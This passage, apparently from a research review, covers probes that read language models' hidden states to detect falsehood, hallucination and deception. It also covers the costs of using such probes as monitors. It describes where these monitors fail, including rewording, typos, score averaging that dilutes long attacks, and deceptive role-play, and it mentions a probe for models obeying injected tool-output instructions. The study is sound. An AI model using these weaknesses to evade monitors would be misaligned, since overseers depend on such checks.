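*Truth is Universal* (2024) found this structure in real models. One direction separates true from false in both plain and negated statements, and a second reverses when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on plain statements picks up a blend of the two, while training on both kinds lets it isolate the first. The paper's classifier, which builds on this finding, is right about simple statements 94% of the time. There may be more than two such directions, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a range of them, from general ones to ones specific to a single domain.

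Newer models seem to have less of this problem. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
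| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached 83% on unfamiliar topics with Llama-2-7B. Adding "not" to familiar facts was evidently a harder test than changing the topic. Bao and colleagues found that the kind of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, so they attribute the earlier failures to the models and not to the probes. That may not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their model was larger than Llama-2-13B. Levinstein and Herrmann also read layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60, whereas Bao and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart, which was always in the first half of the network.

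Bao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Probes trained on single statements had AUCs above 0.5 on every topic, though "or" was harder for three of them. An AUC above 0.5 is only better than chance, and a probe with an AUC of 0.55 would be useless to a monitor.

### Typos, word order and translation

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of surface changes. It covers four datasets and ten models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset is Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The other three pair right and wrong answers with questions from MMLU, school science and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

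One study compared three methods. Two were probes, one linear and one MLP, that read the hidden state at the last token of a statement. The third reads no hidden states. It asks the model whether the statement is correct and uses the probability of the model's reply.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the data and tested them on held-out statements altered in the same way. A drop in AUC therefore means that the hidden states of true and false statements have become harder to separate, not that the probe was tested on an unfamiliar style. A probe trained on clean text would usually do no better on the altered statements, and might do worse.

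To measure how far an alteration takes a statement from ordinary text, they used the model's perplexity over its N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. These are the results for the MLP probe on Llama-3.1-8B with Azaria and Mitchell's statements:

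| Alteration | Effect on perplexity | Effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One to five typos | rises | falls in step with perplexity |
| A stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters | rises | falls in step with perplexity |
| Clauses reordered, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | rises | falls in step with perplexity |
| Machine translation into French or Spanish | no measurable rise | falls more than perplexity would suggest |
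| Negation, which reverses the truth value | none | none |

Before any alteration, all three methods had AUCs of at least 0.96 on these statements. Haller and colleagues summarise the drops by fitting a line to AUC against perplexity, where a steeper negative slope means a less robust model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's slope was −0.46 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, −0.42 on TruthfulQA, −0.87 on school science and −1.89 on MMLU. The MLP probe's slope was no flatter on the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, so gaps in the model's knowledge don't explain the decline.

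They conclude that a model's representation of truth depends on how closely the text resembles its training data. OLMo's training data is public, so they checked this more directly by counting how often each statement's six-token sequences occur in it. Statements with common sequences tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69), and the AUC fell as the sequences became rarer.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't fall below −1, and theirs reach −5.3. If the slopes measure AUC lost per unit of perplexity, they make models that predict text well look less robust. Suppose the AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.80 in two models, while the perplexity rises from 20 to 60 in one and from 10 to 30 in the other. The second slope is twice as steep, although the AUC falls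 by the same amount. This could be why the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which should have lower perplexity on most text, came out as the least robust.

The apparent robustness of the smaller Gemma model is also doubtful. Its linear probe had a slope of exactly zero, with no error, on all four datasets. A probe that never learned to separate anything would produce the same result.

Haller and colleagues' result for negation is compatible with Levinstein and Herrmann's, despite appearing to contradict it, because the two teams asked different questions. Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe trained mostly on plain statements, while Haller and colleagues trained theirs on the negated statements themselves. In the two-number example, the weights (1.5, −1.5) separate negated statements perfectly, even though the weights learned from plain statements fail. So truth can be easy to read in both kinds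 of sentence even when it lies along a different direction in each.

Translation is harder to interpret. The model may know fewer facts in French, and the translation software may have garbled some claims.

### Paraphrase

People normally reword text in less extreme ways than adding typos or stray commas. The most worrying result for ordinary paraphrase comes from Zolfaghari (2026), *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and one on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe then classified which copy an average hidden state came from. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model on the original questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on 106 reworded questions.

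There are three reasons to think that this exaggerates the effect of wording:

1. The probe distinguishes two models, not true and false text in one model. Fine-tuning leaves its own mark on the hidden states. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies on data that had nothing to do with honesty, a probe could still tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction it used overlapped little with the honesty direction, but the near-perfect scores leave little room to tell how much each contributes.
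2. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, so the copies in the paraphrase test may have been fine-tuned with different settings. If the probe's direction came from one pair of copies and the test data from another, the AUC could collapse without any rewording.
3. The kind of rewording hardly mattered. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.587 after swapping words, 0.593 after restructuring the sentence and 0.579 after translating the question into another language and back. Yet the probes kept AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, where every question was new. It would be strange for a direction to survive entirely new questions but not a few synonyms.

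Testing the original wording on the copies used for the paraphrases would help determine whether paraphrasing caused the low AUC. If the AUC were already low with the original wording, paraphrasing would not be the cause.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a very mild form of rewording on Qwen2-7B, which they hadn't fine-tuned, and found almost no effect. They added stock openings such as "To be precise," and "Simply put," but left the rest of each answer unchanged. The probe reads the last token, which comes at the end of the same words either way. A probe trained on the original TruthfulQA answers reached an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, within the range of 0.91 to 0.94 that their probes reached on new questions with the original answers.

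Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in their data and standards of success. Bao and colleagues used short, regular sentences, and their changes left the text grammatical and ordinary. Haller and colleagues intended most of their alterations to make the text unlike anything in the training data. They would count a fall in AUC from 0.96 to 0.75 as brittleness, while Bao and colleagues would count it as successful transfer. None of these studies shows how natural paraphrases of a whole claim affect a probe on an ordinary model.

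### What changes when the probe reads every token

If a probe reads only the last token, an unusual word in the middle of the sentence can affect the score only through its effect on later tokens' hidden states. A token-level probe also reads the hidden state at the unusual word itself, which holds information about the word's spelling and rarity as well as any sign of falsehood.

Token labels also create the kind of link in the two-number example, because annotators mark names, dates and quantities as false far more often than "the" or "of". A probe can therefore lower its training loss by scoring every number somewhat higher. The 2025 probe on Qwen may have done this when it flagged harmless numbers and an oddly spaced question mark. Replacing "Lincoln" with "the 16th president" then leaves the claim unchanged but adds a number that the probe may flag.

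Typos can also change how a word is tokenised. "London" may be a single token, while "Lodnon" splits into several, none of which were labelled in the probe's training data. A probe that ignores "not" would flag the last word of "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", which is true, and fail to flag "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", which is false.

No study described here has tested how a token-level probe responds to paraphrase. A suitable test could work like this:

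1. Write each claim in a true and a false version, and put both through the same ten or so rewordings. The deciding word should come last, as in "The capital of France is London" and "France's capital city is London". "London is the capital of France" belongs in a separate set, because nothing is false yet at "London". There, the question is whether the peak moves to "France".
2. Keep only the wordings after which the model itself gives "Paris" a higher probability than "London". This removes cases where the model, not the probe, has lost the fact.
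3. Record the score of the deciding word before the sigmoid, and the highest score among all the other words. The second figure shows whether a rewording creates false alarms elsewhere.
4. Add versions that change only the form, such as a double space, a misspelling, or "two thousand and two" for "2002".

The main result would be a ratio:

R = (standard deviation of the false word's score across wordings) / (average gap between the false and the true word in the same wording)

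R is ideally 0. At 1, the wording typically changes the score as much as whether the claim is true. For the three wordings of "London" and "Paris" at the start of this section, the standard deviation is 1.8 and the average gap is 4.6, so R is about 0.4, even though the AUC is perfect. The test should also report how many claims the probe flags in some wordings and passes in others, since this inconsistency would show up in monitoring.

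Rewordings by a person or another model are off-policy text. To test on-policy text, you could sample many answers to one question from the probed model and group those that make the same claim. The wordings would then differ only in ways that the model itself produces.

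## Sensitivity to topic and text type

A probe can confuse other features besides wording with falsehood. In long answers, false details are often more obscure than true ones, and the model's confidence in them is often lower. The table shows where a probe that relied on such a feature would go wrong.

| What the probe has learned | A true token it would flag | A false token it would miss |
|---|---|---|
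| The name is obscure | "Ngerulmud" in "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud" | "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" |
| Dates and citations are often invented | "1859" in "Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859" | "fish" in "A whale is a fish" |
| The model is unsure | "Canberra", from a model that nearly wrote "Sydney" | "Chicago" in a confident "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" |
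| The text sounds dishonest | "Yes" in a company spokesperson's honest admission of a fault | "Toronto" in a sincere "The capital of Canada is Toronto" |

Probes learn some of these features from the labels. Obeso and colleagues labelled entities as hallucinated when their annotating model couldn't verify them, so a probe trained on those labels can learn to treat obscure entities as false.

In their short-answer data, from TriviaQA, falsehood instead coincides with ignorance. They sampled five answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, so a probe can do well just by detecting whether the model knows the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, entropy alone had an AUC of 0.94 on these questions, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92, but entropy's AUC was only 0.74 on long answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, though, the probe's AUC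 on the trivia questions was 0.95, against 0.84 for entropy.

### Short answers and long ones

Short answers are easy to label because you only have to compare each one with the known answer. Annotating each long answer with web searches cost Obeso and colleagues about $0.70. They therefore used Llama-3.1-8B to test whether linear probes trained only on short answers would work on long ones, and vice versa.

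Probes trained on long answers did well on the trivia questions, with AUCs less than 0.05 below those of probes trained on trivia. Probes trained on trivia transferred less well to long answers, where their AUCs were about 0.10 below those of probes trained on long answers. Training on more short trivia answers helped, but the gap remained at every training set size.

Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the data rather than the probe's capacity. Part of it could come from how they selected the trivia questions. If a probe trained on those questions has mostly learned to detect when the model doesn't know the answer, it should do worse on long answers, where uncertainty is a weaker guide to errors. Long answers also contain things that trivia answers lack, such as citations and true details right beside false ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

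### Medicine, mathematics and types of entity

The main probes, trained on a mix of long and short answers, were also tested on health questions from HealthBench and mathematical problems from MATH, neither of which was in their training data. The table lists AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B, then Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test text | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.87 |
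| HealthBench | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| MATH, whole solutions | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.86 |

The probes lost nothing on the health questions, while the uncertainty measures lost 0.06 to 0.11. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than the uncertainty in the model's output, but weaker evidence that they transfer to a new subject, because the LongFact++ training prompts already covered medical topics.

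MATH is a bigger change, since a faulty calculation usually contains no invented name or date. But semantic entropy did as well as the linear probe on the smaller model, so the model's uncertainty about its final answer may explain much of the result. Length may also contribute, because each solution gets the score of its highest-scoring token. If every token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the probe would flag 10% of 100-token solutions and 39% of 500-token ones, and harder problems probably have longer solutions. But length can't explain the probe's lead over token entropy, because Obeso and colleagues scored both the same way.

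A probe can also get a respectable AUC from the type of entity alone. Suppose half the entities in a text are citations, 60% of them false, and half are people, 20% of them false. A probe that gives every citation the same high score and every person the same low one can't tell a false citation from a true one. Three quarters of the false entities are citations, though, and two thirds of the true ones are people, so its AUC is

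0.75 × 0.67 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.67) ≈ 0.71

Computing the AUC separately for each type removes this advantage. Obeso and colleagues did so for the entities in Llama-3.1-8B's answers, using an automatic tagger to sort them into dates, people, organisations and so on. The AUCs were broadly similar across all types with at least 200 examples, which suggests that the probe isn't limited to one type, such as dates or names.

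As with wording, scores can shift without changing the AUC. If true and false dates alike scored somewhat higher than names, a monitor with a single threshold would flag more true dates than true names. The reported recall at 10% false alarms doesn't show such shifts either, because the threshold is set separately for each dataset.

### Text written by another model

Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes for five models and tested each probe on the other models' answers. The probe's own model read each finished answer, and the probe scored that model's hidden states rather than those of the model that wrote it. The AUCs were still typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model's own text. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when its training answers came from Llama-3.1-8B as when they came from Mistral.

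A probe can therefore detect most of these errors without information about what the model that wrote the text had learned or how uncertain it was. It may instead use what the model reading the text has learned. If Llama invents an architect called Henrik Vandermolen and Qwen reads the text, Qwen's hidden states can't contain Llama's uncertainty, but Qwen probably has no information about the architect either.

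Models of similar size know many of the same facts. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) compared Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in pairs. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair could answer, both could answer about 82% on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

Two other findings by Obeso and colleagues fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, although they also had more trainable parameters. Every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model states true facts that a smaller model reading the text hasn't learned, so the smaller model's probe can't identify them as true. These errors would be false alarms caused by obscurity, which depends on the model reading the text.

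Good average transfer can hide worse transfer for some errors. When Simhi and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair could answer correctly, the two models rarely got the same questions wrong (an overlap of 0.09 to 0.16). They also report that a probe trained on a general dataset detected a model's own errors less well than one trained on data built for that model. A model's own hidden states may therefore matter most for errors on questions it could answer correctly.

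### When the model is wrong with confidence

A model can produce both the true sentence "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" and the false sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" from the same strong association between Obama and Chicago. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hidden states distinguish such errors from correct answers.

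They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 short factual sentences. To sort the errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject, such as "Barack Obama", and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated, meaning that the model had relied on something it links to the subject. All other errors counted as unassociated. Separate detectors then had to tell each kind of error from correct answers:

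| AUC of the detector | Associated errors, LLaMA | Unassociated errors, LLaMA | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that a probe can respond to obscurity rather than falsehood. Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. The probe still did better than chance on associated errors, while the other two detectors performed at chance, so the hidden states contain some further signal.

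Associated errors make up a larger share of the errors about well-known subjects. Among the most viewed subjects, 14% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among the least viewed, the figures were 1% and 94%. A probe that mostly detects missing knowledge will therefore miss a larger share of the errors about well-known subjects.

Part of this contrast comes from how the errors were sorted, because an error counts as associated if it depends on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But associated errors and correct answers also resembled each other when Cheang and colleagues interfered with the hidden states directly. The weakness also extends beyond simple probes. When they fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions on which it made associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind, compared with 82% when they fine-tuned and tested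 it on unassociated errors.

A token-level probe might do better than 0.69. In most of their analysis, the last token comes just before the answer, so a probe there reads "of" rather than "Chicago". Orgad and colleagues got better results from the answer tokens than from the end of the question. The sentences were also short completions, so the figures may not hold for long answers.

Simhi and colleagues found a smaller weakness by taking questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asking them again with a different prompt. The models then got 3% to 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when prompted to reply truthfully and accurately. The models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty.

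Methods that withhold uncertain answers did badly on these confident errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, had already found this for several measures of output uncertainty. But linear probes on the hidden states did only slightly worse on confident errors than on errors in general. Probes trained with one style of prompt also lost less than 5% when tested with another.

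The two results may differ because Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether the model had learned the right answer. If the model has no link between Obama's birth and Honolulu, nothing in its hidden state conflicts with "Chicago". In the polar bear case, the model has learned the right answer, and its hidden state may retain a trace of it even when the output is confident. A probe's result may therefore depend less on the model's confidence than on whether the model has learned the right answer. This is a guess, since the two teams used different questions and layers.

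Probes remain largely untested on partial knowledge, where a model answers a question correctly only some of the time. Simhi and colleagues excluded these questions, which made up 3% to 5% of the total, and Obeso and colleagues excluded them from their trivia data. Such questions ought to be hard for a probe. If a model gives the right birth year in only three answers out of five, each time after the same text, nothing before the year can distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

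### Statements about things that don't exist

Unfamiliar statements can also shift a probe's boundary between true and false. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained sAwMIL, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, to separate true statements from all others in 16 models. They then relabelled one group of untrue statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the originally true statements changed class.

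| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random numbers in place of hidden states | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Relabelling well-known fiction changed little, probably because the models represent it separately from real facts. The hidden states for made-up names were much closer to those for real facts, so relabelling statements about them shifted the boundary. In the word definitions, the made-up statements also outnumbered the true ones, which must have increased the effect. But the medical data had similar numbers of made-up and fictional statements, 1,000 and 804, and relabelling the made-up ones still changed about nine times as many verdicts.

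Nobody building a monitor would deliberately label nonsense as true, but counting unverifiable entities as hallucinated is a similar choice in the opposite direction. Dies and colleagues report similar results when they labelled such groups false instead of true. How a probe scores a true but obscure name may therefore depend on how unverifiable names were labelled in its training data. Dies and colleagues' probe judges whole statements, so the size of the effect on single tokens is unknown.

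### Falsehood and the intent to deceive

A model can write "The capital of Canada is Toronto" by mistake or because someone told it to lie. A falsehood probe should flag "Toronto" in both cases, but a deception probe should flag it only in the second. A deception probe may also be right to flag a true statement that the model chose in order to mislead.

Probes trained to detect lies have also fired on text that is neither false nor deceptive. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a lie detector on Mistral-7B with pairs of honest and dishonest statements, then read its score at every token on other kinds of request. The detector fired on lies the user had asked for and on most invented answers to questions about things that don't exist. But it also fired on short stories, correct computer code and correct reasoning. It fired more strongly on a simple subtraction problem about "qubiots",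 a made-up word, than on one about dollars. It also fired while the model described a common misconception in order to correct it.

The researcher suggested that the detector responded whenever the model did something other than recall facts. Adding stories to the training data as examples of honest text stopped the false alarms on fiction but not on reasoning.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied a kind of deception probe that can't learn falsehood from its training labels. The model reads each factual statement in the training data twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, and the label depends only on the instruction. Training omits the last five tokens, so for a statement about the largest mammal the probe may get only "The blue whale is the", labelled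 0 after one instruction and 1 after the other.

Researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. They take this to mean that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the text.

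No single pair worked well everywhere. Across ten deception datasets, the average AUCs were:

| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on separate data | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best-matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each matched probe using the same data on which they report its AUC, so some of the gain must be luck. But the probe that did best out of 16 on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In new tests written for 16 types of deception, the matching probe beat the default probe for 12 of them.

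The default probe also gave false alarms on honest replies. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, it answered truthfully. The default probe flagged the reply as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may score honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On one dataset where models are under pressure to deny facts they know, its AUC was 0.374, so honest replies tended to score as more deceptive than lies.

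These results show how much a probe depends on the contrast in its training data. If the false answers came from a model instructed to lie, a probe could learn to detect the instruction and miss honest mistakes. The results don't measure how well a token-level falsehood probe works, because the probes they come from average their scores over a reply and look for intent to deceive.

### One signal or several cues?

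These findings have two possible explanations. Models may have a general signal of correctness, which probes find if their training data is varied enough. Alternatively, probes may learn a bundle of cues, such as obscurity and doubt, whose usefulness varies by domain. The two explanations predict the most different results for confident errors on familiar subjects, where those cues are missing.

| Result | If there is a general signal | If there are several cues |
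|---|---|---|
| No loss on health questions | Expected | Possible, since the training data covered medicine |
| Detection of wrong maths solutions | Expected | Possible if doubt shows in both kinds of text |
| Probes trained on short answers do worse on long ones | Possible if short answers don't isolate the signal | Expected |
| Transfer between models | Expected | Expected if the models lack the same knowledge |
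| Poor detection of associated errors | Hard to explain | Expected |
| Only a small loss on confident errors when the model knows better | Expected | Hard to explain |
| Different deception probes for different datasets | Possible, since intent is a different property | Expected |

The results best fit a mixture of two signals. Probes seem to pick up a broad signal that the model isn't recalling something it knows, and perhaps a weaker one that the text conflicts with something it does know. The first would transfer well because ignorance causes errors in every domain. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, for example, 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated. A probe relying on this signal would also flag lucky guesses and miss confident misconceptions. The second signal would explain why Cheang and colleagues' probe did better than chance on associated errors, and why Simhi and colleagues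 saw only a small loss when the model knew the right answer.

Pairs like the Chicago sentences offer a way to look for the second signal in a token-level probe. Both sentences have the same subject and contain the same token, "Chicago", so the name's obscurity and type cannot explain a difference in score. If the score were consistently higher in the false sentence across many such pairs, matched for the probability the model assigned to the name, the probe would be detecting more than missing knowledge.

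## What the errors cost a monitor

A token-level probe can highlight doubtful words for a reader, show a second reviewer where to ask questions, or stop a model while it is still writing. The same error costs a different amount in each use:

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting words | The reader checks a true word, and may later ignore the highlights | The reader may trust a false word because it has no highlight |
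| Guiding a reviewer | One wasted question | Nobody asks about the error |
| Stopping generation | The user loses a good answer | The falsehood reaches the user |

### When errors are rare, most flags are wrong

The best probes that Obeso and colleagues trained find about 70% of hallucinated entities in long answers while flagging 10% of the supported ones. Suppose a text has 50 entities, of which 5 are false. On average, the probe gives 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 correct flags and 45 × 0.1 = 4.5 false ones, so fewer than half of its flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

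rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is the recall, f is the false-alarm rate per entity and π is the share of entities that are false. The table shows how much depends on π. Its first row uses the share of unsupported or unverifiable entities that Prasad and colleagues found in Gemma-3-12B's long answers.

| Entities that are false | Flags per 50 entities | Flags that are right | Unflagged entities that are false |
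|---|---|---|---|
| 34.5% | 15.4 | 79% | 15% |
| 10% | 8.0 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 5.6 | 12.5% | 0.7% |

If 2% of entities are false, only one flag in eight is correct. So if a model produces fewer false entities while its probe's error rates stay the same, the probe's flags become less reliable.

A reader who finds seven of every eight highlights harmless will probably stop looking at them, but a reviewer can still use them. In the 10% case, the 8 flagged entities contain 3.5 errors on average, compared with 0.8 in 8 entities chosen at random. In the 2% case, the flagged entities contain about six times as many errors as a random selection of the same size.

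Raising the threshold makes the flags more reliable but lowers recall. For half the flags to be right in the 2% case, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of 1.4% per entity with recall still at 70%. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that performance, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no monitor would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example. Its probes used a model's hidden states to predict whether the model would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of test cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model obeyed.

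### One false alarm can stop a whole reply

A system that stops at the first flag gets a new chance to make a mistake at every token. If each of n true tokens has a false-alarm rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, a 120-token reply has a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. By the same calculation, a probe with a 10% rate per entity would stop 41% of entirely true replies with 5 entities and 99.5% of those with 50. To stop only 1% of the 50-entity replies, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per entity.

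The errors are unlikely to be independent, since neighbouring hidden states reflect almost the same text. Gao points out that without any assumption about dependence, the chance of at least one false alarm in a reply can lie anywhere between p and the smaller of np and 1, which is 1% to 100% for the 120-token reply. If false alarms come in runs of ten tokens, a rate of 1% per token means that a run starts about once every 1,000 tokens, and the reply's chance of a false alarm falls to about 11%.

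Clustering concentrates the flagged true tokens in fewer replies, but the average stays at 1.2 per reply. This helps a system that stops generation, but a reader who gets a false highlight sees a whole phrase marked.

Taking the highest token score also makes long texts look worse than short ones, because adding more text can raise the maximum but never lower it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes below on short prompts and tested them on both short prompts and ones that averaged over 900,000 tokens:

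| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms per short harmless prompt | False alarms per long harmless prompt | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.0% | 14% | 2% |
| Highest single token, for each of 20 learned scores | 1.1% | 82% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% |

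Averaging scores over the whole prompt diluted the attacks so much that the probe missed nearly all of them. Taking the highest single-token scores caught every long attack but flagged most of the harmless prompts. The two probes that used short windows avoided both problems, but they are also more complex than the other two, so window length may not explain the whole difference.

Smoothing scores across tokens is less suitable for detecting falsehoods than for detecting misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) trains a misuse probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one stray token doesn't flag a whole reply. This suits harmful answers, which can go on for paragraphs, but a wrong date may come down to a single token. If that token scores 4 before the sigmoid and its 15 neighbours score −4, the average is −3.5 and the probe misses the error. A falsehood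 monitor can instead keep the highest score for each entity and compare texts by their flags per 100 entities, so that longer texts aren't penalised for their length.

### How soon can an alarm come?

A monitor that stops generation also needs to react quickly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures reaction time using methods from quality control, where the task is to notice that a machine has started producing faulty parts. In text, the change to detect is the first false token.

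Itkin uses two measures. The average run length to false alarm is the mean number of true tokens between false alarms, so a value of 100 means a false alarm rate of 1% per true token. The expected delay is the mean number of tokens from the onset to the alarm. A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so detectors are comparable only at the same average run length.

The standard rule for raising the alarm is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let X be the measurements taken at a token, and let p₁(X) and p₀(X) be how likely those measurements are for false and true tokens. The rule keeps a running total of the evidence:

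S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log(p₁(X) / p₀(X)))

It raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. The total never falls below zero, so a long true passage can't build up credit that would delay the alarm when an error comes. Here is the rule applied to the lighthouse sentence, with invented evidence and a threshold of 4.6:

| Token | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| "architect" | +1 | 1 |
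| "was" | −2 | 0 |
| "Hen" (onset) | +3 | 3 |
| "rik" | −1 | 2 |
| "Vand" | +3 | 5, alarm |

The delay is two tokens. "Hen" alone wasn't enough evidence, and the rule waited for more.

In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden proved a lower bound on the delay of any such rule. If false tokens supply D units of evidence each on average, and the run length to false alarm must be at least γ, then for large γ the delay is at least about

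ln γ / D

Itkin estimates D at 3.5 for the RAGTruth texts. With γ = 100, the bound is ln(100)/3.5 = 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

### How long real detectors take

The detectors that Itkin tested were much slower. They use the same 33 features as the BiGRU detector described earlier. None of these features is a hidden state, so the results show how hard the task is but don't measure a probe. With one false alarm per 100 true tokens, the results were:

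| Detector | Delay for caught onsets (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, fixed threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with the CUSUM rule | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network, which reads only forwards, had the shortest delay, at 11 to 13 tokens, but caught fewer than a third of the onsets. If each miss is counted as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. Most of the gain over logistic regression came from scoring each token better, since the boosted trees, which look at one token at a time, achieved about two thirds of that gain.

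The low recall is partly due to false alarms. An alarm before the onset ends the test and counts as a miss, which helps explain why the CUSUM detector's recall rose from 19% to 32% when the run length to false alarm increased from 50 to 200 tokens.

These results look weaker when compared with chance. In a 120-token text with the onset in the middle, a detector that fires at random, once per 100 tokens on average, has a 55% chance of raising no alarm in the first half and a 45% chance of then firing in the second. It therefore catches 25% of onsets by chance, with an average delay of about 26 tokens. This is only a rough guide because real texts vary in length and onset position, but logistic regression did little better. The recurrent network's recall is also close to chance, but its short delays show that it responds to errors.

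False spans in these texts average about 11 tokens, so an alarm after 31 tokens will usually come when the first false span is over, though the alarm still counts as a catch.

### Is the bound realistic?

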